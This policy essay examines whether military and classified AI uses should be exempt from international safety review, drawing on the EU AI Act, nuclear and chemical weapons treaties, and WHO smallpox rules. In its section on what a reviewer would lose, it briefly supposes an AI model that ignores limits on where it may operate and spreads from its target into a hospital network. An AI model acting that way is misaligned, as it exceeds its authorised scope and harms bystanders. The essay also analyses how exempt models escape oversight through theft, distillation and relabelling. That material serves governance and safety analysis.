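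| Regulation, international agency, chip agreement and allied project (Belfield) | Domestic rules address companies; the allied project makes governments developers | National regulators, with monitoring by an international agency | No imports of the most advanced chips |
| Superintelligence ban (Scher and colleagues) | Yes, with lighter inspection of sensitive sites | US and Chinese inspectors for monitored runs; the Executive Council for wider policy | Sanctions, then sabotage or military action as a last resort |
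| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | No approval of either side's models | Each government for itself | Diplomatic protest |
| US–China statement on human control, November 2026 | Yes, but only how armies use AI | Each government for itself | Diplomatic protest |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No reported terms on military or intelligence work | The companies, with outside auditors | None, since the promises are the companies' and are voluntary |

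## Can classified uses be left out of international review?

Governments can leave classified uses out of a review, and European AI law already does. But an exemption is hard to limit to those uses when the same model also serves the public. A cyber command's hacking tool and an AI lab's public chatbot may run on the same weights, so exempting the command's operations could keep reviewers from examining a model that ordinary customers might also use and thieves might steal.

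### How does European law treat security uses?

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as ministries. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed other parts of Article 2 in July but not this paragraph.

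ECNL (2022), a European civil society organisation, objected that an earlier draft was unclear about a company that builds a system without a government order and then sells it only to armed forces. The final wording seems to exempt that company, because the exemption depends on the purpose of the sale.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption, as the EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding. A military system used for civilian or police work, even temporarily, falls under the act, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. A system sold for both military and civilian purposes falls under the act from the start. But if an army uses a civilian system for military work, that use is exempt.

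If the laboratory sells the same product to the public and to the cyber command, the product has to meet the act's requirements, but regulators have no say over what the command does with it. This split works reasonably well for many of the harms the act addresses. An unfair recruitment tool harms no applicants until an employer uses it, so a regulator loses little by waiting for the civilian use. But a model that can attack power grids is dangerous as soon as someone can steal it.

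It is also unclear whether the exemption covers models. Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the act's duties for the most capable AI fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models", the components developers build such systems around. Article 2's exemption for scientific research mentions both systems and models, so a lawyer could argue that legislators deliberately left military models under the act. A government could reply that Article 2(3) also preserves member states' powers over national security, and that a model trained for one ministry may never reach the market.

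The recital gives two main reasons for the exemption: EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating military AI and lethal force. The second reason is weak for the cyber command's model because no general treaty restricts possessing such a tool.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, and matters of national defence fall outside it entirely. The article also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

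*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls the convention's national security clause a "blanket exemption". That is fair in terms of who benefits, because the clause covers any kind of organisation doing the work. But the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) says that security work must still comply with international law, including human rights treaties. Dual-use systems also stay under the convention insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security.

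The human rights condition could restrain a government that used AI for mass surveillance, since European courts already hear such cases. It would do much less about a poorly secured hacking model. The research exemption also creates a problem for catastrophic-risk reviewers, because it can cover the period when a laboratory trains a model and first holds the weights. According to the Council of Europe, if a system later becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention too. A regulator could therefore review the training, but only after the weights existed.

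The AI Act and the convention both exclude national security, according to an EU text on EU Monitor, which describes the Act as the main EU law for carrying out the convention. A security use that is exempt from one will therefore usually be exempt from the other.

### How do aviation and shipping treaties handle it?

Older treaties exempt military craft but still place obligations on the governments that run them. The Chicago Convention of 1944, the basis of international civil aviation, does not apply to state aircraft, which include those in military, customs and police service. But governments promise to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft.

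In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. The following year the convention's members agreed to add an article against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. Military aircraft remained exempt from the convention's ordinary rules, but states had accepted a further limit on their use.

MARPOL, the 1973 treaty on pollution from ships, exempts warships and other state vessels while they are on non-commercial government service. Each government must still make sure these ships follow the treaty's standards as far as is "reasonable and practicable", without impairing their operations. A navy can interpret those words loosely, but a legislature can set stricter rules. In 1987, the US Congress ordered the Navy to stop dumping plastic at sea. The Navy needed extra time, and eventually fitted its ships with machines that press plastic waste into discs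 for storage.

An AI treaty could use both ideas. The cyber command could promise to guard its copy of the weights at least as well as a commercial laboratory must, and to warn other countries if the model escaped. It could make both promises without revealing a target. But neither existing treaty sends foreign inspectors aboard warships or military aircraft to check compliance, so under an AI treaty modelled on them, the reviewer would have to rely on the command's assurances.

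The exemptions themselves are harder to copy for AI. A warship on patrol is not delivering commercial cargo at the same time, and an outsider can usually see which it is doing. But one copy of a model can help a hospital repair its software while another breaks into a foreign ministry. A thief can also copy a model and leave the owner with the original, which is impossible with a warship.

### Does a private company keep its duties when it works for a ministry?

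The laboratory in the example is a private company, and in a similar dispute the EU Court of Justice held that this mattered. British law let ministers order phone and internet companies to give the intelligence agencies bulk records of who had contacted whom, when and from where. Privacy International, a campaigning charity, challenged this, and the British government argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the EU treaties leave national security to member states.

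In October 2020 the court rejected that argument. EU law regulated how the companies handled their customers' data, and the government's security purpose did not remove their duties. The court then ruled that EU law forbade the general and indiscriminate transfer of such data even to safeguard national security, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) summarises.

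Governments kept some discretion. The privacy directive did not apply when an agency collected data itself without imposing duties on a company, although national law and human rights treaties still applied. In the companion case, *La Quadrature du Net*, the court also let a state facing a serious and genuine threat to national security order companies to retain data for a limited period, subject to independent review.

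Applied to AI, this reasoning favours putting duties on the developer rather than the ministry. A treaty could require every developer to report large training runs and protect the model weights, whoever the customer is. The cyber command's order would not cancel those duties, and the reviewer could enforce them without having authority over the command.

The government could avoid the rule by training the model itself. That would be difficult while most of the expertise is in companies, but the government could borrow their staff, much as the NSA reportedly brought in Anthropic engineers. A treaty would therefore have to specify how much outside help makes a state project count as a company's.

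The ruling does not settle how the AI Act works, because the act's national security exemption covers public and private organisations alike. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), writes that this exemption arguably conflicts with the court's case law, which would override the act. That may go too far, since much of the court's reasoning concerned the wording of one privacy directive, and legislators can choose different wording for another subject. Negotiators could also choose the wording of an AI treaty, and it would be much safer to write the company's duties into the text than to hope that a court would find them there.

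### Where could a treaty draw the line?

A treaty could exempt a user, a use, a model or a facility. The table applies each kind of carve-out to the cyber command.

| Carve-out by | What escapes review | Why general-purpose models strain it |
|---|---|---|
| User | Anything the cyber command runs | The laboratory and its other customers use the same weights |
| Use | Operations against foreign networks, whoever carries them out | The model has the skill before anyone chooses a use |
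| Model | A model that the government labels military | New filters or a little retraining can turn it into a civilian product |
| Facility | Everything inside a military data centre | Someone can copy the weights and take them elsewhere |

A restricted AI product may differ little from a public one. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's latest releases, Fable and Mythos, share one underlying model, as they did in June. Anyone can use Fable, the version with strong safeguards, while organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

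When Anthropic launched the first such pair in June, it said its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. It said the classifiers redirected no requests in more than 95 percent of Fable sessions, and that Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos in those sessions. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for approved cyber defenders and planned to give some biologists a version without the biology safeguards but with the cyber ones. One set of weights would therefore serve at least three groups of users with different permissions.

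Exempting one of those groups would do little harm if the reviewer could still test the weights with every safeguard off. If the reviewer could test only what unexempted users received, it would test Fable but not Mythos. The two would behave identically in almost every session, but a catastrophic-risk reviewer would most need to see the few sessions in which they differed.

Exempting AI from review by use is also difficult because companies keep changing which uses they restrict. In September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 would allow some searching for software vulnerabilities, although its safeguards still blocked the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's. Some work that had needed special access in June was therefore open to the public by autumn. The legal boundary is also unstable. The AI Act exempts national security but covers policing, and the same hacking tool could help catch a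 foreign spy or a gang of fraudsters. According to Verfassungsblog, EU case law distinguishes national security from policing largely by how serious and immediate the threat is, which a developer cannot know when it builds the system.

A treaty that exempts individual models from review needs to define what counts as one model. If it went by product name, a government could exempt Mythos 5.2 while the reviewer examined Fable 5.2, even though the two share the same weights and a thief who copied them would have both. The treaty should define a model by its weights instead. Mythos could then be exempt only if Fable was too, and Anthropic could not sell an exempt Fable to the public.

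A facility is the easiest of the four to identify, because a data centre has a fixed location and a clear boundary. A military site that only ran finished models would also need far fewer chips than one that trained them. But if exemption depended only on location, a laboratory could avoid review by moving its training run to an exempt site.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) suggest in *Mind the Gap* that military AI may need to be separated from commercial models altogether. They worry that personal data in commercial models could help adversaries choose targets, and that these models give attackers new ways into military systems. Although this isn't their reason for suggesting it, separation would also make carve-outs easier to police, because the ministry's model would have its own weights and probably its own staff.

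Governments are moving away from keeping military and commercial models separate. Khlaaf and colleagues describe companies adapting commercial models with military data, and President Trump told agencies in a June memorandum to get the best models to their staff quickly. A separate military model would also be just as useful as a commercial one to anyone who stole it.

### What would the reviewer lose?

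The answer depends on whether the exemption applies when the laboratory trains the model or when the command uses it. Suppose first that a treaty exempts any training run that a defence ministry certifies as military. The cyber command signs a contract, the ministry certifies the run, and the laboratory sends the reviewer no application. The reviewer then cannot ask about the laboratory's plans, test the earlier, smaller models, or check the building's security before it holds anything worth stealing. The reviewer may not even know that the run is taking place.

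Ten months later, the laboratory applies to release a filtered version to the public. The reviewer can now test a real model, which provides better evidence than a plan. But the weights already exist, the command is using them, and the laboratory has spent the money. Refusing the application would keep the public from using the model through the laboratory's service, but it wouldn't make the weights any harder to steal. If testing showed that the model tended to ignore limits on where it was allowed to operate, the best remedy might have been a change during training that nobody had requested. And if the laboratory had never wanted a public release, the reviewer would never have seen the model.

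If every large training run needs approval and the treaty exempts only what the ministry does with the finished model, the laboratory still has to apply. The reviewer can refuse the run or set security conditions, and it can test the finished weights with safeguards off before the command gets a copy.

Once the model enters classified use, the reviewer can no longer see what happens to it. The command may retrain it on records of its past intrusions, connect it to new tools and let it act for longer without an operator's consent. After a few months, the model in use could be quite different from the one the reviewer approved, and the reviewer would not know how many copies existed. If the model moved from its assigned target into a hospital's network, the command might not report it, and the reviewer would have no evidence to justify withdrawing its approval.

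Exempting classified uses from review at deployment limits the reviewer less than exempting them at training, because the reviewer can still act before the weights exist. The government also has a better case for this exemption. Targets and methods lose their value when an adversary learns them, whereas a data centre large enough to train a frontier model is hard to hide. The government would still dislike the training review, which could reveal roughly how capable its next model would be and might end in a refusal. A government that rejects any foreign veto would not accept this arrangement.

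Negotiators could reduce the remaining loss by exempting the command's operations but not its storage of the weights. The command would have to count its copies, secure them to an agreed standard and report any escape, but it would not have to name its targets. Heavy retraining would need a new application, because otherwise approval of a fairly harmless model could also cover a much more dangerous one.

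### How could an exempt model get out?

Theft is the simplest way for a classified model to get out. A military copy is one more copy to steal, though not necessarily the easiest, since a classified site may be better guarded than a company's offices. Intelligence agencies do lose control of their tools, as the exploit behind WannaCry suggests.

Attackers may not need to steal a model's weights. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that they can extract training data or imitate the model by questioning it repeatedly and studying its answers. Anthropic considers this threat serious enough that it gave Fable a classifier against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Such attacks mainly threaten public products, since few outsiders can question a classified model.

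The laboratory could also reuse the exempt model in civilian products. If it sold the same system to ordinary customers, a rule like recital 24 would end the exemption. The rule would be less effective if the laboratory used the military model to generate training data for a new civilian one, because the new model would have different weights and no documented military history. A treaty could require developers to declare every exempt model they had used, but the home state's secrecy laws might forbid this.

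Finally, the laboratory could relabel civilian work as military. If it expected the reviewer to refuse its next commercial model, it could offer the cyber command a cheap contract and ask for a certificate. The government might be glad to help, since it wants its own companies to stay ahead. Verfassungsblog cites the scandal over the Pegasus phone spyware as a bad precedent of governments invoking national security broadly to avoid European oversight.

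Negotiators could prevent some of this by applying the word "exclusively" to the weights. A laboratory that claimed the exemption would then have to give up selling the model, or anything derived from it, to civilians. Vogiatzoglou doubts that systems built only for national security would be profitable. If that is right, few laboratories would claim a military exemption to save a commercial product. The danger would remain with governments rich enough to pay for a whole model themselves.

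### Would major states join without an exemption?

A serious argument for these exemptions is that powerful states may refuse to sign a treaty without them. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the Council of Europe's exemptions as necessary to satisfy many different countries and concludes that a treaty with loopholes is better than none. But Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at ECNL, called the convention's principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce them.

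Aviation and shipping agreements support those who defend an exemption. Nearly every country belongs to the Chicago Convention, including those with the largest air forces, and it is hard to imagine the United States or the Soviet Union letting civil aviation officials inspect their bombers. The Council of Europe's convention is weaker evidence. The United States, Israel and Japan helped draft it, but China did not, so it cannot show that an exemption would bring rival powers into the same agreement.

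International review can reduce risk even if it leaves out classified uses. Warships are a small part of the world's shipping, so MARPOL could reduce most pollution from ships without covering them. Companies likewise supply most of the AI that criminals can get, including the models behind the autumn's cyberattacks. Reviewing commercial releases could make such attacks harder even if every military model stayed secret, as long as the review also covered open-weight models.

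The comparison with warships fails if the exempt models are the most dangerous ones. Governments want models with strong hacking ability and the safeguards turned off, and a small number of these could account for a large share of the possible harm. The exempt category might also grow, because developers and governments would both have reasons to move work into it. A shipping company can't use the warship exemption to avoid the rules in this way, because a tanker in naval service could no longer carry paying cargo.

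Exempting classified uses could even make rivals less willing to join. China presumably worries more about the NSA's models than about an American company's chatbot. If a treaty opened Chinese laboratories to foreign reviewers but exempted the NSA, Beijing would give up secrets and get little of what it wanted. Washington could object to an exemption for Chinese military models for the same reason. Both governments might prefer a limited military allowance that each had to declare over a complete exemption.

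## How do nuclear and chemical weapons treaties permit military work within limits?

Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons let states do some military work with dangerous materials if they declare it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a country that has renounced nuclear weapons run submarines on uranium, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member make a small amount of nerve agent to test its gas masks. The chemical rule is a bounded allowance, meaning permission for military or protective work up to a declared limit, with reporting or inspection. The nuclear rule requires reports but sets no limit.

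A limited allowance might suit both sides of the cyber command's dispute better than an exemption, because the command could keep its model and other countries would know roughly what it had. But inspectors can't weigh a model as they can uranium or nerve agent.

### How does uranium leave the inspectors' accounts?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, bans most of its members from having nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives. The ban doesn't cover submarine reactors, which are not explosives, and some of the governments that negotiated the treaty wanted to keep the option of building them.

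The IAEA checks the ban through nuclear safeguards, which have nothing to do with the filters on AI models. Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors take their own measurements, use seals and cameras between visits, and report how much material is missing from each accounting area, with a margin of error. The template for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), applies safeguards only to peaceful activities. As VCDNP (2023), a research centre in Vienna, explains, the NPT did not prohibit military uses without an explosion, so the negotiators needed a procedure for uranium that moved into one. They put it in paragraph 14, which works as follows:

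1. The state tells the IAEA that it intends to use uranium in a military activity that the treaty allows. It makes clear that this will not break any promise to use the uranium only peacefully, and that it will not put the uranium into a nuclear explosive while safeguards are off.
2. The state and the agency agree, as far as they can, on when safeguards will stop and restart, and on what the state will report.
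3. While safeguards are off, the state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uranium, and of any exports.
4. Safeguards resume as soon as the uranium returns to peaceful use. Carlson (2021), who used to run Australia's safeguards office, stresses that they lapse only while the uranium is in the permitted military use.

The agency's agreement covers timing, procedure and reporting. It must not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". The IAEA therefore has no control over the submarine, but it can delay its agreement to seek better reporting before the uranium leaves its accounts. This leverage is limited because the agency must agree as promptly as possible, and a state can take most disputes to three arbitrators whose decision binds both sides.

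If an AI treaty copied paragraph 14, the cyber command would declare its model and promise not to use it for anything the treaty banned. The international body could ask how many copies existed and when the model might return to civilian use. It could not reject the model, no matter how badly the model did on the cyber test.

### Why are the first submarines so contentious?

Australia and Brazil are on course to be the first countries without nuclear weapons to acquire nuclear-powered attack submarines, according to *Navigating Responsible Stewardship of Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Kwong and Dalton, 2026). No country has used paragraph 14 in the more than fifty years since negotiators wrote it.

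Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. The suppliers would seal the reactors, which would contain weapons-grade uranium, for the life of each vessel. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) report on Australia describes visits to a naval base and the planned construction site, as well as environmental sampling. Australia and the agency were still discussing what the agency would verify before the uranium left safeguards, how long the arrangement would last and when safeguards would resume. They had not reached agreement by September 2026.

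Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, calls paragraph 14 a loophole. He expects several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium to leave IAEA safeguards accounting in Australia, Brazil and South Korea. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium as enough for one bomb, so a tonne of Australia's fuel would be enough for about forty bombs.

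In *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026), the British foreign ministry (FCDO) argued for all three partners that the NPT's drafters had foreseen naval reactors and that the treaty allows transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment. This is a good answer to those who call the procedure a loophole, since the negotiators wrote it on purpose, but the uranium is still just as useful in a bomb.

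The design of the submarines is more reassuring. To reach the fuel, Australia would have to cut open a very expensive vessel and put it out of service, which its allies would probably notice. Australia has also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse such promises. He wants inspectors to measure the uranium before the suppliers seal the reactors, then check tamper-proof seals when the submarines are in port.

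China also objects to the procedure. In a paper that the IAEA circulated in 2025, China asked for governments to discuss AUKUS and paragraph 14. The AUKUS partners regard this request as political interference. They argue in *Agenda item 5(d): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna, that states have always negotiated safeguards directly and in confidence with the agency. Once the Australian arrangement is ready, it will go to the IAEA's board of governors "for appropriate action".

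China has a military reason to dislike these submarines, but other countries also have an interest in the terms, because later applicants will cite them as precedent. The phrase "appropriate action" leaves open whether the board could reject a finished arrangement. An AI treaty should settle that point before the first government asks for an allowance.

### Is Brazil's programme safer?

Brazil plans to use uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which is much harder to turn into a bomb. But Brazil makes its own fuel and would have to refuel its submarine every seven to ten years or sooner. Rauf therefore sees more ways for material to go missing there than in Australia, which would receive sealed reactors from abroad and have no enrichment plant. For Brazil, he proposes that inspectors count the fuel elements and watch every refuelling.

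Brazil's agreement with the IAEA mentions submarines and provides for "special procedures". The IAEA's report on Brazil, *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), shows slow progress on these procedures. Brazil opened talks in December 2021 and submitted a proposal the following May. In September 2024, inspectors tested a way of checking a land-based prototype reactor without seeing sensitive information. The talks were still going on in 2025, according to *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, from the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna.

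The negotiators have plenty of time. *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (Petrov, 2026) reports that the country's first nuclear submarine is 13 years late. A frontier model could be obsolete before its reviewer finished negotiating on a similar timetable.

*Aplicação de Procedimentos Especiais de Salvaguardas no Complexo de Manutenção Especializada* (Maia and Albuquerque, 2024) notes that Brazil's arrangement could become the basis for later ones. South Korea is the next candidate. It intends to make low-enriched fuel at home, according to *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Davenport, 2026). In November, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi welcomed the country's commitment to its nonproliferation obligations (*IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans*, The Korea Herald, 2026).

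Rauf recalls that in 2004 the IAEA found that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in unreported experiments. Iran told the agency in 2018 that it, too, had decided to build naval reactors at some point. A rule that accommodates Australia is also available to governments that inspire much less confidence.

### Which countries are exempt from most of this?

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which all tested a weapon before 1967. They do not need paragraph 14, because the treaty does not require them to put their nuclear material under safeguards. All five have accepted some inspection voluntarily.

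The clearest example of a carve-out is the US version of the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. It took effect in 2009. The United States accepted the standard terms, except where they would give inspectors access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The United States decides what the exception covers and does not have to declare how much material it has left out.

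Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty also exempts from European safeguards any material that a state is specially processing for defence, or has processed for defence and placed in a military establishment.

This privilege for the five suited the NPT, whose main aim was to stop more countries from getting the bomb, but it would be a poor model for AI. The United States and China have the leading laboratories, so if a treaty let both decide what to show, international reviewers would miss most of the models they care about. Copying the NPT would also deny every other country the same rights because it arrived too late, which has been a grievance under the nuclear treaty since it began.

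### How much nerve agent may a country make?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same limits to all 193 members.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless a state intends it for "purposes not prohibited" and holds only types and amounts that fit those purposes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. They also include military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, so an army may use a toxic rocket fuel. The state's purpose matters, as it does in the Biological Weapons Convention, but the negotiators of the chemical treaty also set numerical limits.

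The strictest numerical limits apply to Schedule 1, the list of chemicals with the greatest potential as weapons and few peaceful uses, including sarin, VX and mustard gas. A state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may hold no more than one tonne in total at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year. It must also be able to justify the amount, so a state that kept 900 kilograms to test a few hundred gas masks could still be in breach.

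The rules on production are tighter still. Most production must take place at a single small-scale facility, in reaction vessels that hold no more than 100 litres each. The state may approve one other facility to make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective work. Separate allowances cover medical and research laboratories. For the facilities that need approval, the state declares what they made in the past year and what it expects them to make in the next. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit and compare the declarations with the records, equipment and stocks.

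A tonne is tiny compared with the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members have declared and destroyed. The United States destroyed the last of these in July 2023. But a tonne of VX contains roughly 100 million lethal doses, since around 10 milligrams on the skin can kill an adult. The limit therefore makes it hard to supply an army with chemical weapons from a legal laboratory but does almost nothing to prevent an assassination.

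### What if a country hides something?

Routine inspections cover declared sites. If a member suspects another country of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection anywhere on that country's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of its 41 members. In the draft superintelligence agreement by Scher and colleagues, any council member can block an inspection. The chemical weapons rule is much better for a small country that suspects a large one.

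The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them inside within 108 hours. It cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate what they see under managed access, which means inspection within agreed limits that protect secrets. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and restrict chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a few rooms at random. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing illegal is there.

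The idea grew out of a disagreement in the 1980s, when the United States proposed inspections anywhere at short notice and its own military then began to worry about what Soviet inspectors would see. British officials held practice inspections at their own sensitive sites and found that a host could protect most secrets without turning inspectors away.

As far as is publicly known, no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that makes an accusation usually relies on intelligence it does not want to reveal. The host has several days to clean up, and if inspectors find nothing, it can claim innocence. It may also demand an inspection in return. Governments have also had less confrontational options. After the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the OPCW to analyse samples from British territory, which required no access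 to Russia. The first request for a challenge inspection will seem more hostile the longer members go without making one.

American law further weakens the threat of inspection. Under the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, the president may refuse any request to inspect an American facility if the inspection may threaten national security. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal could be legal under American law and still violate the treaty. No president is publicly known to have used this power, but other governments have to assume that one might. An American agency with a secret model would presumably want the same clause in any law implementing an AI treaty.

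### Have the limits worked?

Both treaties have been more effective at controlling what states declare than at finding what they hide. Destroying the declared chemical stockpiles is one of the great successes of disarmament, but two members of the chemical weapons treaty have almost certainly violated it since joining.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. International investigators later concluded that its forces had used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After President Assad fell, the OPCW estimated that he might have left more than a hundred sites undeclared. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, but the following year someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain blamed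 Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

No public evidence shows that either government diverted chemicals from a declared protective laboratory. This counts somewhat in the allowance's favor, since legal defensive work does not seem to have been the usual route to a weapon. The lack of evidence could also mean that cheats avoid the places inspectors visit.

The nuclear record is similar. Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programmes while members of the NPT. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes undeclared nuclear material and activities at three Iranian locations, which the agency believes were part of an organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency's board told Iran to declare its remaining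 enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/3/26* (2026) noted that the status of the programme was still unclear three months later.

None of these governments used paragraph 14 to hide its work, but this proves little because no country has completed an arrangement under it. The first test will come when Australia receives a submarine in the early 2030s.

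### What could inspectors count instead of kilograms?

The treaties' accounting methods work badly for model weights. The theft of a kilogram of uranium should show up in the next inventory, but the copying of a model would not, because the original is still there. Using nerve agent also depletes the stockpile, whereas the same model can be used to attack thousands of networks.

In this respect a model is more like a bacterial culture than a chemical. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial, which helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. An AI treaty would have to limit computing power, copies, sites or users rather than the weights themselves.

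For AI, the closest equivalent to a treaty limit on the weight of a material is a limit on computing power. Chips are physical, expensive and fairly easy to count in a large data centre. A limit on the computing used to train the cyber command's model would restrain its capability for a while. But the limit would have to fall regularly to stay as strict, because developers keep learning to get more from the same computing power, whereas a tonne of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1997.

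A limit on the computing used to run the model would restrict the size of an operation. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of $168 of computing to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest practice network. If the command could spend only $10,000 a day, it could afford about 60 such attempts. That would make it difficult to attack thousands of organisations at once, but it would not protect any particular hospital. The one-tonne limit has the same weakness, since it restricts an army's use of chemical weapons more than an assassin's. The computing limit also would not bind a thief, who would run the stolen model on other computers.

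A limit on copies of a model is very hard to verify. The command could show inspectors two copies and keep a third on a disk in a safe. Even an accurate count would be a poor measure of the danger, because one copy can do the work of many if it has enough chips. Counting copies is still worthwhile as a security rule.

A limit on sites looks more promising. The treaty could require the command to keep the weights at one declared location, much as the chemical convention concentrates production at a single small-scale facility. It could also limit the speed of the building's external connection. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief would need just over two hours to send them out at one gigabit per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, and someone might notice in that time. The model's instructions to a foreign network are mostly text, so they would still fit through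 the slower connection.

Managed access would suit this rule well. Inspectors could check the cables, the locks and the procedure for searching staff as they left, while the command covered its screens and kept its targets secret. But some military users, such as a ship or an army unit that expected to lose contact with headquarters, would want their own copies, and the government would then ask for more sites.

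A limit on users would make it easier to hold someone responsible. The command could name the officers who may start an operation and record what they asked the model to do. But this limit would do little to restrict scale, because one officer can start any number of agents.

The most useful allowance would probably be one site with a limit on the chips installed there, because inspectors can see both without reading anything secret. This would reduce the risk of theft and of very large attacks, but the reviewer still could not tell whether the model obeyed orders or whether the command had aimed it at a hospital.

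Inspectors would also find it harder to catch cheating on AI limits. Nerve agents and uranium leave traces that laboratories can detect long after someone has cleaned a room. A command with 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection could move a forbidden copy of a model elsewhere and wipe the disks. Inspectors might still find suspicious gaps in the records, or more chips than the command had declared, but they would have no comparable physical traces to test.

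Finally, somebody would have to keep the limits up to date. Members of the chemical convention agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, 20 months after the Salisbury attack, and the change took effect the following June. Given how much AI models improved between April and December 2026, an AI treaty that took 20 months to change a limit would usually be enforcing one meant for an earlier generation of models.

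## When have states had to ask an international body for an exception?

States have had to ask for an exception in at least two fields. Scientists who want to experiment on live smallpox virus need permission from the World Health Organization (WHO), and a government that wants to keep producing a chemical banned for damaging the ozone layer needs the agreement of the other members of the Montreal Protocol. In both cases outsiders examine whether the exception is needed, as an international reviewer might do with the cyber command's application. Under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, by contrast, a state that stays within the rules doesn't have to persuade anyone that it needs its submarines or its nerve agent.

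### Who may experiment on smallpox virus?

Smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. WHO confirmed in 1980 that vaccination had wiped out the disease, and over the next few years laboratories destroyed their samples of the virus or sent them to one of two official collections. One is at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is now at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Siberia.

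WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) sets out the rules. Only these two laboratories may work with live virus, and they need WHO's permission first. No other laboratory may hold more than 20 percent of the virus's genome, and nobody may genetically engineer the virus or try to make it from DNA.

A scientific subcommittee reviews each proposal. WHO's Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola is the smallpox virus) then assesses whether the research is essential for public health and whether it requires live virus. The committee includes members from every WHO region. The WHO secretariat gives final approval, and in 2018 it approved ten continuing projects.

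Research on the drug tecovirimat passed this review. There were no smallpox patients to test the drug on, so scientists at the CDC tested it on monkeys infected with the live virus. In July 2018 tecovirimat became the first drug American regulators approved for smallpox. Most of the committee thought live virus was still needed to develop a second drug that worked differently, but saw no need for it in vaccine research beyond the studies already approved.

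The committee has also refused American proposals. Third World Network's *Dangerous Proposal for “Gain of Function” Modification of Smallpox Virus* (2016) reports that the committee turned down three in 2014–15. Third World Network campaigns against such research, but one of the scientists who made the proposals, Peter Jahrling, described his own in a documentary. Jahrling, who worked on biodefence for the US government, wanted to adapt the virus to monkeys for drug research. He said WHO objected that eradication had worked because smallpox infected only humans. A monkey-adapted strain might survive in wild animals if it escaped. Jahrling still thought the idea was brilliant, but there is no public evidence that he went ahead without permission.

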